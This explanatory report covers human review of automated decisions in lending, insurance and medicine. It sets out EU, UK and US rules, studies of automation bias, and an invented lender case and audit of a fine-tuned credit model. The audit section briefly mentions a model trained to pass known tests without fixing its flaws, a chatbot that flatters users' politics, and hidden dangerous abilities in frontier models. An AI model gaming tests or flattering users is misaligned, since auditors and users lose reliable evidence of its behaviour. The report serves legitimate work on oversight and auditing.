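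The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no *meaningful* human involvement, and firms must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A British lender can automate refusals more freely than a European one, but a refusal still counts as solely automated if the reviewer only clicks "confirm".

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as jobs, housing, education, lending and health care. From 1 January 2027, businesses must tell people before using it and explain the outcome on request. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, including one for businesses that offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

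The rules define human involvement more precisely than any of the European laws. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business whose staff do all this before deciding falls outside the rules. Much bank lending also falls outside them, because the underlying privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

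Colorado passed a much broader AI law in 2024, with duties to prevent discrimination, assess each system's impact and offer an appeal. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, so it can apply even if a person makes the final choice. After an adverse result, the deployer must explain the decision and the tool's role within 30 days. The person can correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Companies will surely disagree about what that means, since a careful review of a small loan could cost more than the loan would earn.

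### Decisions about medical care

American health insurance has some of the firmest rules on prior human review. Under California's SB 1120, only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or reduce care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Insurers may use software to help with the review, but may not let it make the denial.

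Federal rules are similar for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose over government-run Medicare. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a health professional with suitable expertise must review the decision. In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that a software prediction of how long a patient will need care can't by itself justify ending that care. If the software predicts 17 days in a nursing home, the plan still has to examine the patient's condition before it stops paying on day 17.

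The appeal is also unusually strong. If a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a doctor who had no part in that decision must reconsider it. If the plan still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. Patients can then go to an administrative judge and, for larger sums, to a federal court.

Neither set of rules stops software from approving care on its own. This makes sense because a wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment, which is worse than an insurer losing money on a wrongful approval.

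### American credit refusals

An American lender can refuse an applicant without human involvement, but it has to give its reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the lender to send a notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors.

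This system works best when the mistake is in the credit report. An applicant who thinks the lender misjudged correct information has no general right to have the decision reconsidered.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Who reviews | Deadline | Remedy | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Significant, solely automated decision | A person at the firm, on request | One month, extendable by two | Human intervention, chance to contest | May 2018 |
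| EU consumer credit directive | Credit assessment involving automated processing | The lender, on request | Notice of refusal without delay | Explanation and review | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system | Trained overseers, but not every decision | None | None for the individual | 2 December 2027 for credit |
| AI Act Article 86 | Significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | Nobody | None | Explanation | August 2026, but uncertain in effect until the high-risk rules apply |
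| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A person at the firm, on request | None specific to the safeguards | Human intervention, chance to contest | February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Technology replaces human judgment in a significant decision | A person who can overturn it, if the firm offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | 45 days for an explanation, extendable by 45 | Opt-out or appeal, and explanation | 1 January 2027 |
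| California SB 1120 | Denial of care as not medically necessary | Licensed clinician, before the denial | Usually five business days, or 72 hours if urgent | Complaint to the insurer, then independent medical review | January 2025 |
| Colorado's AI law | Adverse decision that an automated tool materially influenced | A person, where commercially reasonable | Notice within 30 days | Explanation, correction, reconsideration | 1 January 2027 |
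| Medicare Advantage rules | Denial of care as not medically necessary | Health professional before the denial, a different doctor on appeal | Usually 30 days for an appeal before treatment, or 72 hours if urgent | Reconsideration, then independent review | Current rules on individual review since January 2024 |
| US credit law | Refusal of credit | Nobody | Notice within 30 days | Reasons, and correction of credit reports | 1970s |

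### Why the duties follow the use

These duties rarely depend on how the model was built. The lender would owe the applicant the same reasons and the same review if it had bought a simple scorecard instead. If it used CR-1.0 only to sort its archive, it would owe her neither.

The developer of Example-8B-Instruct could not carry out these duties because it doesn't know that application 88412 exists, holds none of the applicant's documents and has no power to lend her money. The GDPR puts the duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The American rules put them on the creditor or insurer for much the same reason.

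A developer of general-purpose models owes people human review and an appeal when it makes such decisions about them itself, for example by using its own model to reject job applicants. Suppose instead that a company fine-tunes a model on loan records and sells credit scores to twenty banks, which refuse almost everyone with a low score. Under the SCHUFA ruling, those scores could count as decisions under Article 22, even though the company never lends any money. A company that only offered a model's weights for download would not be making such decisions, because it would not be scoring anyone.

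### Application 88412

The invented applicant asked for €10,000, and her appeal shows what each person needs in order to do more than repeat the previous step.

| Date in 2028 | Step | Who acts | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Recommendation | CR-1.0 | Application form, monthly income and spending, record of late payments |
| 3 March | Refusal | Loan officer | The same data, the bank statements, the recommendation and the model's known weaknesses |
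| 6 March | Notice | Customer service | The officer's reasons, the result of changing the figures, instructions for an appeal |
| 13 March | Appeal | Applicant | The notice and the figures that the lender used |
| 20 March | Second review | Senior officer with no part in the refusal | Original documents, the applicant's objection, the first officer's reasons |
| 22 March | Correction | Senior officer and data team | Cause of the error, and the decision log |

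The loan officer sees spending of €2,350 against an income of €2,600 and agrees with the model's recommendation. The notice gives high monthly spending as the main reason, states both figures, and explains that the model would have recommended approval if the applicant's spending had been €1,900 or less.

She can see at once that €2,350 is wrong. The program that adds up bank statements had counted a monthly transfer of €600 to her own savings account as spending, and the true figure is €1,750. If the notice had given only "insufficient affordability" as the reason, she would not have seen the error and might well not have challenged the decision.

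The senior officer starts with the bank statements and the applicant's letter, and looks at the model's recommendation only after reaching her own view. Running CR-1.0 again on the same figures would be worthless as an appeal, because the lender uses it at temperature 0 and it should produce the same recommendation. Running it with the corrected figure is useful for confirming that the error caused the recommendation. The senior officer also needs the authority to approve the loan herself, because sending the case back to the first officer with a comment would give the applicant only a second opinion.

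Here the senior officer approves the loan, but an appeal does not guarantee approval. If the refusal had stood, the lender would have had to explain why and tell the applicant where else she could complain. Depending on her objection, that could be the data protection authority, a financial ombudsman or a court.

The lender then corrects her record and searches its decision log for other customers with transfers between their own accounts. Suppose it finds 310, of whom 40 were refused a loan. Most of those 40 probably never noticed the mistake, so the lender should reopen their cases without waiting for appeals. The same program prepared the training files, so the data team has to check them before anyone retrains the model.

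## Does human review catch the model's errors?

The loan officer who signed the refusal of application 88412 had the bank statements but accepted a spending figure that was €600 too high, and the applicant had to find the mistake herself. Experiments with doctors, bankers and recruiters suggest that such oversights are common. Reviewers catch some of a model's errors but miss many others, and they seem to do best when they have information that the model lacks.

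### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the best-known case against relying on reviewers. Green examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some require that a person be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven require the person's involvement to be "meaningful".

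Human review depends on people being able to tell good advice from bad, and Green argues that they mostly can't. Police officers in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrode risk-assessment software, they often did so to detain defendants it had recommended releasing. Explaining the software's output sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it. Such results are to be expected, since an organisation usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

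Requiring human review that doesn't work can do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because he would have received the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change some sentences, and then judges need to be able to spot its errors.

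Human review also shifts blame to the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had chosen to use the system, and he said it was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, the hypothetical lender could blame a wrongful refusal on the loan officer who signed it.

Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human review works, and to get public approval before they use it. He doesn't want to remove the reviewers. His article is about governments, but he thinks much of it applies elsewhere.

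### The replies

Review sometimes works, and one of the best examples is in Green's own article. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused some scores to be miscalculated, and the staff overrode many of these. They had spoken to the people who made the reports, so they had information that the score left out.

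*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things a reviewer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that institutions should plan for reviewers who may be incompetent or have bad incentives. An article in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. The article concludes that firms should have to test their reviewers.

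These replies accept much of Green's argument and, like him, want evidence before anyone relies on review. They disagree with him mainly about what better design can achieve. Green calls this an open empirical question but doubts that design can achieve much. He adds that even perfect reviewers could not fix a system whose purpose is unjust. This objection seems stronger against predictive policing than against checking whether someone can afford a loan.

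### Doctors given wrong advice

The most direct test with a language model is a randomised trial from Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors who took part in 2025 had all completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors saw sound recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

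Doctors who received sound advice from the model averaged 84.9% on their diagnoses and reasoning, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Using the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of each group used it. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap arose because bad advice misled doctors and how much because they lacked good advice.

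Experience helps reviewers catch a model's errors, but even experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Loan officers also see long runs of sound recommendations, though a credit model should be wrong less often than the suggestions in this experiment.

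Both experiments used artificial errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) instead studied errors that a working system made on its own. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from a system built on the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout and could change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and corrections outnumbered new mistakes by almost five to one.

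The most relevant cases for a lender that relies on review are those in which the doctor was right and the system was wrong. In these cases, the doctors kept their correct answers 64.6% of the time. They did so in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the system's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a recommendation to refuse a loan would be harder to resist if it came with a quotation from the applicant's file.

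### Doctors who resisted it

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs each, with an AI that was wrong in about 2.5 of the 12. Some doctors saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw similar images, a map of the areas of the photograph that influenced the prediction, or an explanation written by a language model. The doctors' first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. Experienced doctors benefited whether or not the AI was right.

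Members of the public were easier to mislead. In a separate, simpler task, 623 of them had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points if they saw only its prediction, and by 21.1 points if they also saw the language model's explanation.

Expertise probably explains part of the contrast. But the doctors' task was so hard that they rarely had a correct answer that the AI could lead them to change, so the study is weaker evidence of resistance to the AI's errors than it first appears.

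### Bankers and recruiters

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to the lender's situation. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did sums against the clock and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

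Next, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. Some worked alone, some had the fair model's advice and some had the generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

In a conference summary by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, professionals choosing between two people followed a model's advice 55% of the time, whether or not the advice was biased. The warning made no difference to this rate. Choosing at random would match the advice about half the time, so the professionals were hardly deferring to the model. They failed as a safeguard because they were no more suspicious of the biased model than of the fair one.

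The fair model reduced bias against women but not bias based on nationality, and participants tended to prefer applicants from their own country. In interviews, they said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed, which may have encouraged them to put the company first, but real lenders reward good loans too. The lender therefore can't rely on its loan officers to catch discrimination, and has to test CR-1.0 for it.

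### Health insurance denials

American health insurers provide evidence from real decisions, although much of what people say about their software is still allegation.

In November 2023, patients' estates sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients on its Medicare Advantage plans (Payerchin, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). The program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The complaint puts the tool's error rate at 90%, based on how many denials were reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, the case has survived a major challenge and the company has had to hand over internal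 information. No court has found that the allegations are true.

Cigna has faced similar allegations over PxDx, software that checks whether a test matches the diagnoses for which the insurer will pay. In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients then sued. Cigna disputes this account and describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that speeds up payment.

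Neither tool is known to be a fine-tuned language model, but both disputes depend on whether the person who signed a denial had really reviewed it. The lender will face the same question.

The figures on appeals are more reliable, though they cover all denials, whether or not software was involved. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, collects 2025 figures from the largest insurers. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests to approve treatment in advance, and reversed 67% of appealed denials. The reversal rate ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene.

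Medicare Advantage insurers issued 4.1 million prior authorization denials in 2024 (AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026)). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials and won at least partly in 80.7% of those appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. This is the latest appeal rate because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

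### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of the denials were wrong. The share of wrong denials is actually:

error rate = a × w + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of denials that are appealed, w is the share of those appeals that succeed, and u is the error rate among denials that are not appealed. For 2024, a is 0.115 and w is 0.807, but u is unknown. From the appeal figures alone, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if every unappealed denial was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong.

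Doctors probably appeal the denials they expect to be overturned, which would make u lower than w. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

Even a reversal doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake, because the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. The reversal rate also depends on the appeal system. Reversals were less common in Medicaid managed care (47%) and on the federal insurance marketplace (43%) than in Medicare Advantage. According to KFF, government inspectors have suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers examine appeals more closely because an independent reviewer automatically sees every denial they uphold.

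### The lender's 800 wrong refusals

Suppose that CR-1.0 recommends 10,000 refusals and 800 of them are wrong. This error rate is lower than the one-in-seven rate at which loan officers disagreed with the model in the test files, on the assumption that the officers were sometimes wrong. All the figures here are invented.

1. Loan officers catch 40% of the 800 errors, or 320, which leaves 480.
2. Of those 480 applicants, 10% appeal, or 48.
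3. The lender reverses 80% of the 48 refusals, or about 38.
4. About 442 people remain wrongly refused.

So more than half of the errors survive two rounds of human review. The lender's reversal rate is a poor measure of this, because it also depends on how many of the 9,200 people whom the lender was right to refuse decide to appeal. If none of them do, the lender reverses 80% of the refusals that are appealed, and looks careless. If 10% of them appeal and lose, it reverses 38 of 968 appealed refusals, or 4%, and seems to make few mistakes, even though 442 wrong refusals stand in both cases.

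The same arithmetic shows where an improvement would help most.

| Change | Wrong refusals that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 442 |
| Every justified appeal succeeds | 432 |
| 30% of wrongly refused applicants appeal, instead of 10% | 365 |
| Officers catch 60% of errors, instead of 40% | 294 |
| The model makes half as many errors | 221 |

Perfecting the appeal process would help only ten more people, because so few appeal. Clearer refusal letters would help more, since they might persuade more people to appeal. Halving the model's errors would help the most, which supports Green's view that the remedy for a bad algorithm is to improve it or stop using it.

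### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

The lender could hide CR-1.0's recommendation until the officer has recorded a provisional decision. In the study by Xu and colleagues, both doctors and members of the public did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion first. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that a language model's explanations produced particularly strong deference when they came first.

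A trial with 70 American doctors, however, suggests some benefit from seeing the AI's analysis first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues report scores of 85% for doctors who saw the AI's analysis first, 82% for those who saw it second, and 75% for those without AI. The overall difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, but doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial mainly shows that good advice is useful early. Reviewers whose job is to catch bad advice should still reach their own decision before seeing the AI's.

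Having officers record a provisional decision before they see the model's output won't be enough by itself. All the doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the system was wrong. But the record would at least let the lender count how often officers change their minds, and in which direction.

The model must not see the reviewer's opinion either, because it then can't give an independent second opinion. In a sample of cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had the doctor's answers, and 3% when it did not.

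### Warnings from other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a different approach on 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the advice's accuracy. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice.

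The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. The trial also can't show which part of the warning worked. Other models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, especially if they share the first model's weaknesses. The lender could still try the warning cheaply, and officers could use the red light to focus their time on the most doubtful files.

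### Planted test cases

An employer can also plant errors to test its reviewers, much as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. The lender could add invented applications with wrong recommendations to the officers' normal work, and remove them before anyone sends a decision letter.

None of the trials above tested planting wrong recommendations as a workplace routine, so it is uncertain how much this would improve officers' attention. It is more clearly useful for measuring how many errors officers catch, because the lender knows which recommendations are wrong. With about 92 planted cases, the lender could estimate a 40% catch rate to within ten percentage points. The planted errors need to resemble the model's real mistakes, such as counting a transfer to savings as spending, because officers who catch absurd errors may still miss realistic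 ones.

### Time for each file

One person spending 1.2 seconds on each refusal could get through 10,000 in 3 hours and 20 minutes. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one officer's working year. A lender that plans for much less time should explain what it expects its officers to read.

The trials above didn't compare different time limits, so the right number of minutes is a matter of judgment. A daily cap on files is probably better than a minimum time per file, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it. A firm should also avoid quotas that reward speed, since agreeing with the model is usually the fastest choice.

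### Random review of accepted recommendations

Appeals reveal errors only in the cases that people challenge. To learn about the rest, the lender can randomly sample files in which the officer accepted the model's recommendation and have a senior officer decide them again without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision.

In the example, 480 of the 9,680 refusals that remain after the officers' review are wrong. A sample of 400 would contain about 20 wrong ones. Allowing for chance, the lender could conclude that it had wrongly refused between about 280 and 690 people. This range is wide, but far more informative than an 80% or 4% reversal rate. The estimate depends on the senior officer being right, so difficult files may need two people.

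The sample should also include approvals. A customer who receives a loan she can't afford is unlikely to appeal, and the lender may not discover the mistake until she misses a payment.

### Published override rates

An override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. A rate near zero is a good reason to suspect that nobody is reviewing the recommendations. But a high rate is not reassuring by itself because, as Green points out, people often override algorithms that were right. Two banks could both report a 5% override rate even if officers at one approved applicants whom the model had wrongly recommended refusing, while officers at the other refused applicants whom it had correctly recommended approving.

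Setting a target for the override rate would make it less informative, since officers who had to override 5% of cases could pick them arbitrarily. The lender should instead publish separate override rates for refusals and approvals, with the number of cases behind each rate and the results of the planted cases and random reviews. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. For example, an officer who learned that she had reversed refusals for 12% of men and 4% of women with similar finances could examine those decisions for bias.

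## How does an auditor examine a fine-tuned model from data to decision?

Any override rates, test scores or provenance record that the hypothetical lender published could be wrong, so an auditor checks them against evidence that the people who produced them could not easily have altered. The most thorough method is to start from decisions about real applicants and trace them back to the model, its training data and the people who approved it.

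Suppose an auditor visits the lender in October 2028. The lender has refused about 10,000 applications since December 2027, first with CR-1.0 and, since June, with CR-1.1. The audit and all its findings are invented.

### Six steps

The auditor picks 300 refusals at random from the loan system, which sends the refusal letters, because the model's decision log may be missing some. If none of the 300 has a particular fault, she can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than about 1% of refusals.

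| Step | Evidence she needs | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Find each refusal in the decision log | Loan system, decision log | A refusal with no log entry |
| Trace it to a checkpoint, dataset and approval | Registry, file hashes, provenance record | A hash that doesn't match, or a use that nobody approved |
| Rerun it | Logged inputs and settings, the same checkpoint, the applicant's original documents | Wrong inputs, or a different recommendation that nobody can explain |
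| Test the base and fine-tuned models side by side | Both sets of weights, new test applications | A serious fault that the lender had not found |
| Inspect access to the checkpoints | Access log, approved requests, staff records | Access without a current approval, or a gap in the log |
| Check what the reviewers changed | Recommendations, officers' decisions and reasons, appeals | Officers who almost never disagree with the model, or known errors that nobody corrected |

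**Tracing.** The log has entries for 298 of the 300 refusals. The other two date from an afternoon when the logging server was down but the officers kept working. The auditor recalculates the log's chain of hashes and finds that the last one matches a copy held outside the lender. The recalculated hashes of the model files also match the copies held outside.

There are two problems with the approvals. Four of the 298 applications were for more than €25,000, the limit set by the head of credit risk. Her acceptance of the model's lower refusal rate for harmful requests expired on 30 June 2028, and nobody has renewed it. Ojewale and colleagues also propose that the log record the rollout stage, so that an auditor can tell whether a disputed decision came from a limited pilot or from normal use.

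**Rerunning.** The lender kept one locked copy of CR-1.0 with its data protection regulator's agreement. Without that copy, the auditor could trace the early decisions but not repeat them. She runs the logged inputs through the recorded version with the same prompt template and settings, and gets the same recommendation in 295 of 298 cases. The other three were close calls in which small rounding differences between processors could change the recommendation. If the lender had been using a different version that disagreed with the recorded one on 5% of applications, she would have expected about 15 mismatches.

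A match shows only that the model gives the same answer to the same inputs. Application 88412 would have passed, because the log contained the same wrong spending figure the model had received. The auditor therefore recalculates the inputs for 60 of the files from the original bank statements. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, has similarly said of AI agents that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

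**Testing side by side.** The application form includes a nationality field for identity checks. The auditor writes 2,000 pairs of applications that differ only in nationality and runs both models on them.

| Model | Pairs with different recommendations | Against the foreign applicant | In the foreign applicant's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example-8B-Instruct | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| CR-1.1 | 88 | 79 | 9 |

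The base model's changes look random, while CR-1.1's mostly go in one direction. By Hacker and Holweg's test, this means the fault comes from the fine-tuning, probably from the loan officers' past decisions. CR-1.1 had passed every test in the lender's change plan because none of them covered nationality. This is the most serious finding of the audit. Removing the nationality field is an obvious first remedy, but the lender would have to test again in case the model infers nationality from other data.

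**Access.** The auditor compared the permissions with a staff list from the personnel department and found that an engineer who changed departments in August still has permission to query a checkpoint, though he has not used it. She also has someone open a checkpoint at an agreed time and checks that an entry appears in the log. Her own reading of the logs should leave an entry too.

**Reviewers.** A sample of refused applications can't show how often officers overrule the model's recommendations to refuse, because those applicants got their loans. The auditor therefore takes a month's 1,000 recommendations to refuse and finds that officers approved the loan in 31 cases, far below the rate of one in seven in the test files. The officers seem to be deferring to the model. Having other officers decide some of the cases without its advice would help confirm this. The auditor also finds that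 the lender has reopened only 37 of the 40 refusals that the savings-transfer error may have caused.

In a hospital, editing a model's draft may be the equivalent of overriding the model. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a fine-tuned assistant that drafts notes after patients' visits, and a safety office that notices delays in following up abnormal test results. Investigators would want to know how often clinicians had accepted the drafts almost unchanged.

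### Who may audit

The AI Act does not require the lender to commission an audit like this one. Under Article 43, providers of most systems on the high-risk list, including those for credit and recruitment, carry out their own conformity assessment. They check that their quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compare the technical documentation with the rules for high-risk systems, and confirm that the system's design and monitoring match the documentation. They then sign a declaration of conformity.

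Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the main exception on the list. Their providers need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they have fully applied the official European standards. AI in a product with its own safety law follows that law's procedure, so diagnostic software, as a medical device, will usually need an outside assessor. A hospital's fine-tuned model may therefore get an independent check before launch that a bank's model does not.

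Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker than an outside audit, and the provider knows its system best, but in the invented audit only an outsider thought to test nationality. A bank's internal audit department is a reasonable compromise if it reports to the board and had no part in building the model. The financial supervisor can also inspect the lender after launch. It has the legal power to see documents and data, while a private auditor depends on a contract for that access.

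### Certificates and standards

A lender may offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that it manages AI well. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, that describes a management system for AI. An outside certifier checks that the organisation has an AI policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, controls its data and suppliers, and audits itself. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

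The certificate covers the organisation's procedures within a scope the organisation chooses, which might include its customer-service chatbot and leave out lending. Even if lending is in scope, the certifier does not confirm that a particular checkpoint is accurate or fair. The lender could follow its retraining procedure perfectly, keep its certificate and still use a model biased against foreign applicants. The certificate would give the auditor some reason to expect orderly records, but she would still have to complete all six steps.

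The certificate also does not establish compliance with the AI Act. The Act reserves a presumption of compliance for systems that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The presumption applies once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and it extends only to the requirements the standard covers. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had come out for high-risk systems.

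An auditor judging bias, accuracy or human oversight therefore has no official test to apply. The lender and its auditor have to choose a limit and defend it, for example by deciding whether it is acceptable for nationality alone to change 1% of recommendations. Two competent auditors could choose different limits, and a lender that compares auditors will prefer the one with the more generous limit.

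### What an auditor needs to see

The lender could give its auditor a web page where she enters applications and reads the recommendations. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little, and they distinguish several kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it would add at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to her inputs | Tests with paired applications |
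| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each answer | A way to tell narrow refusals from clear ones |
| White-box | The weights and internal calculations, and the ability to fine-tune | A faster search for inputs that make the model fail |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, internal test results | The likely source of a fault |

A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so black-box tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would most affect the output and use that to guide the search for failures.

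Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor could test a thousand conversations and find no flattery, but the next one might contain some. If she could show that the model's internal calculations carry no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal, she would have much stronger evidence that it can't adapt its answers to the user's politics. She could run the same check for nationality at the lender. Finding a trace would not prove that the model uses it, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for this are imperfect.

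Others trust querying more. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case. Black-box tests work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves, so the paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more.

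At the lender, the auditor could find the nationality bias with queries alone. She needed outside-the-box access for almost everything else, including the expired approval, the wrong spending figures and the officers' habits. She hardly examined the model's internals. For a credit model, records and data seem more valuable than internal calculations, but the reverse may be true for a frontier model that could have a hidden dangerous ability.

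Developers object that auditors might leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection:

- **Technical.** The auditor sends her analyses to the developer's server, which runs them on the model without letting her copy the weights. She could first develop them on a mock model and mock data.
- **Physical.** She works in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.
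- **Legal.** She signs a confidentiality agreement and, like a financial auditor, must avoid conflicts of interest.

They add that a developer's own staff may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. Still, they expect developers to limit access unless the law requires more.

Customers' privacy is the harder problem for the lender, because auditing 300 refusals exposes 300 people's finances to the auditor. She can do most of the work on the lender's premises, using files with names and account numbers removed. She needs original documents only for the 60 files whose inputs she recalculates.

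### Evaluators inside AI companies

Since autumn 2026, some frontier developers have let outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, employee-like access. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

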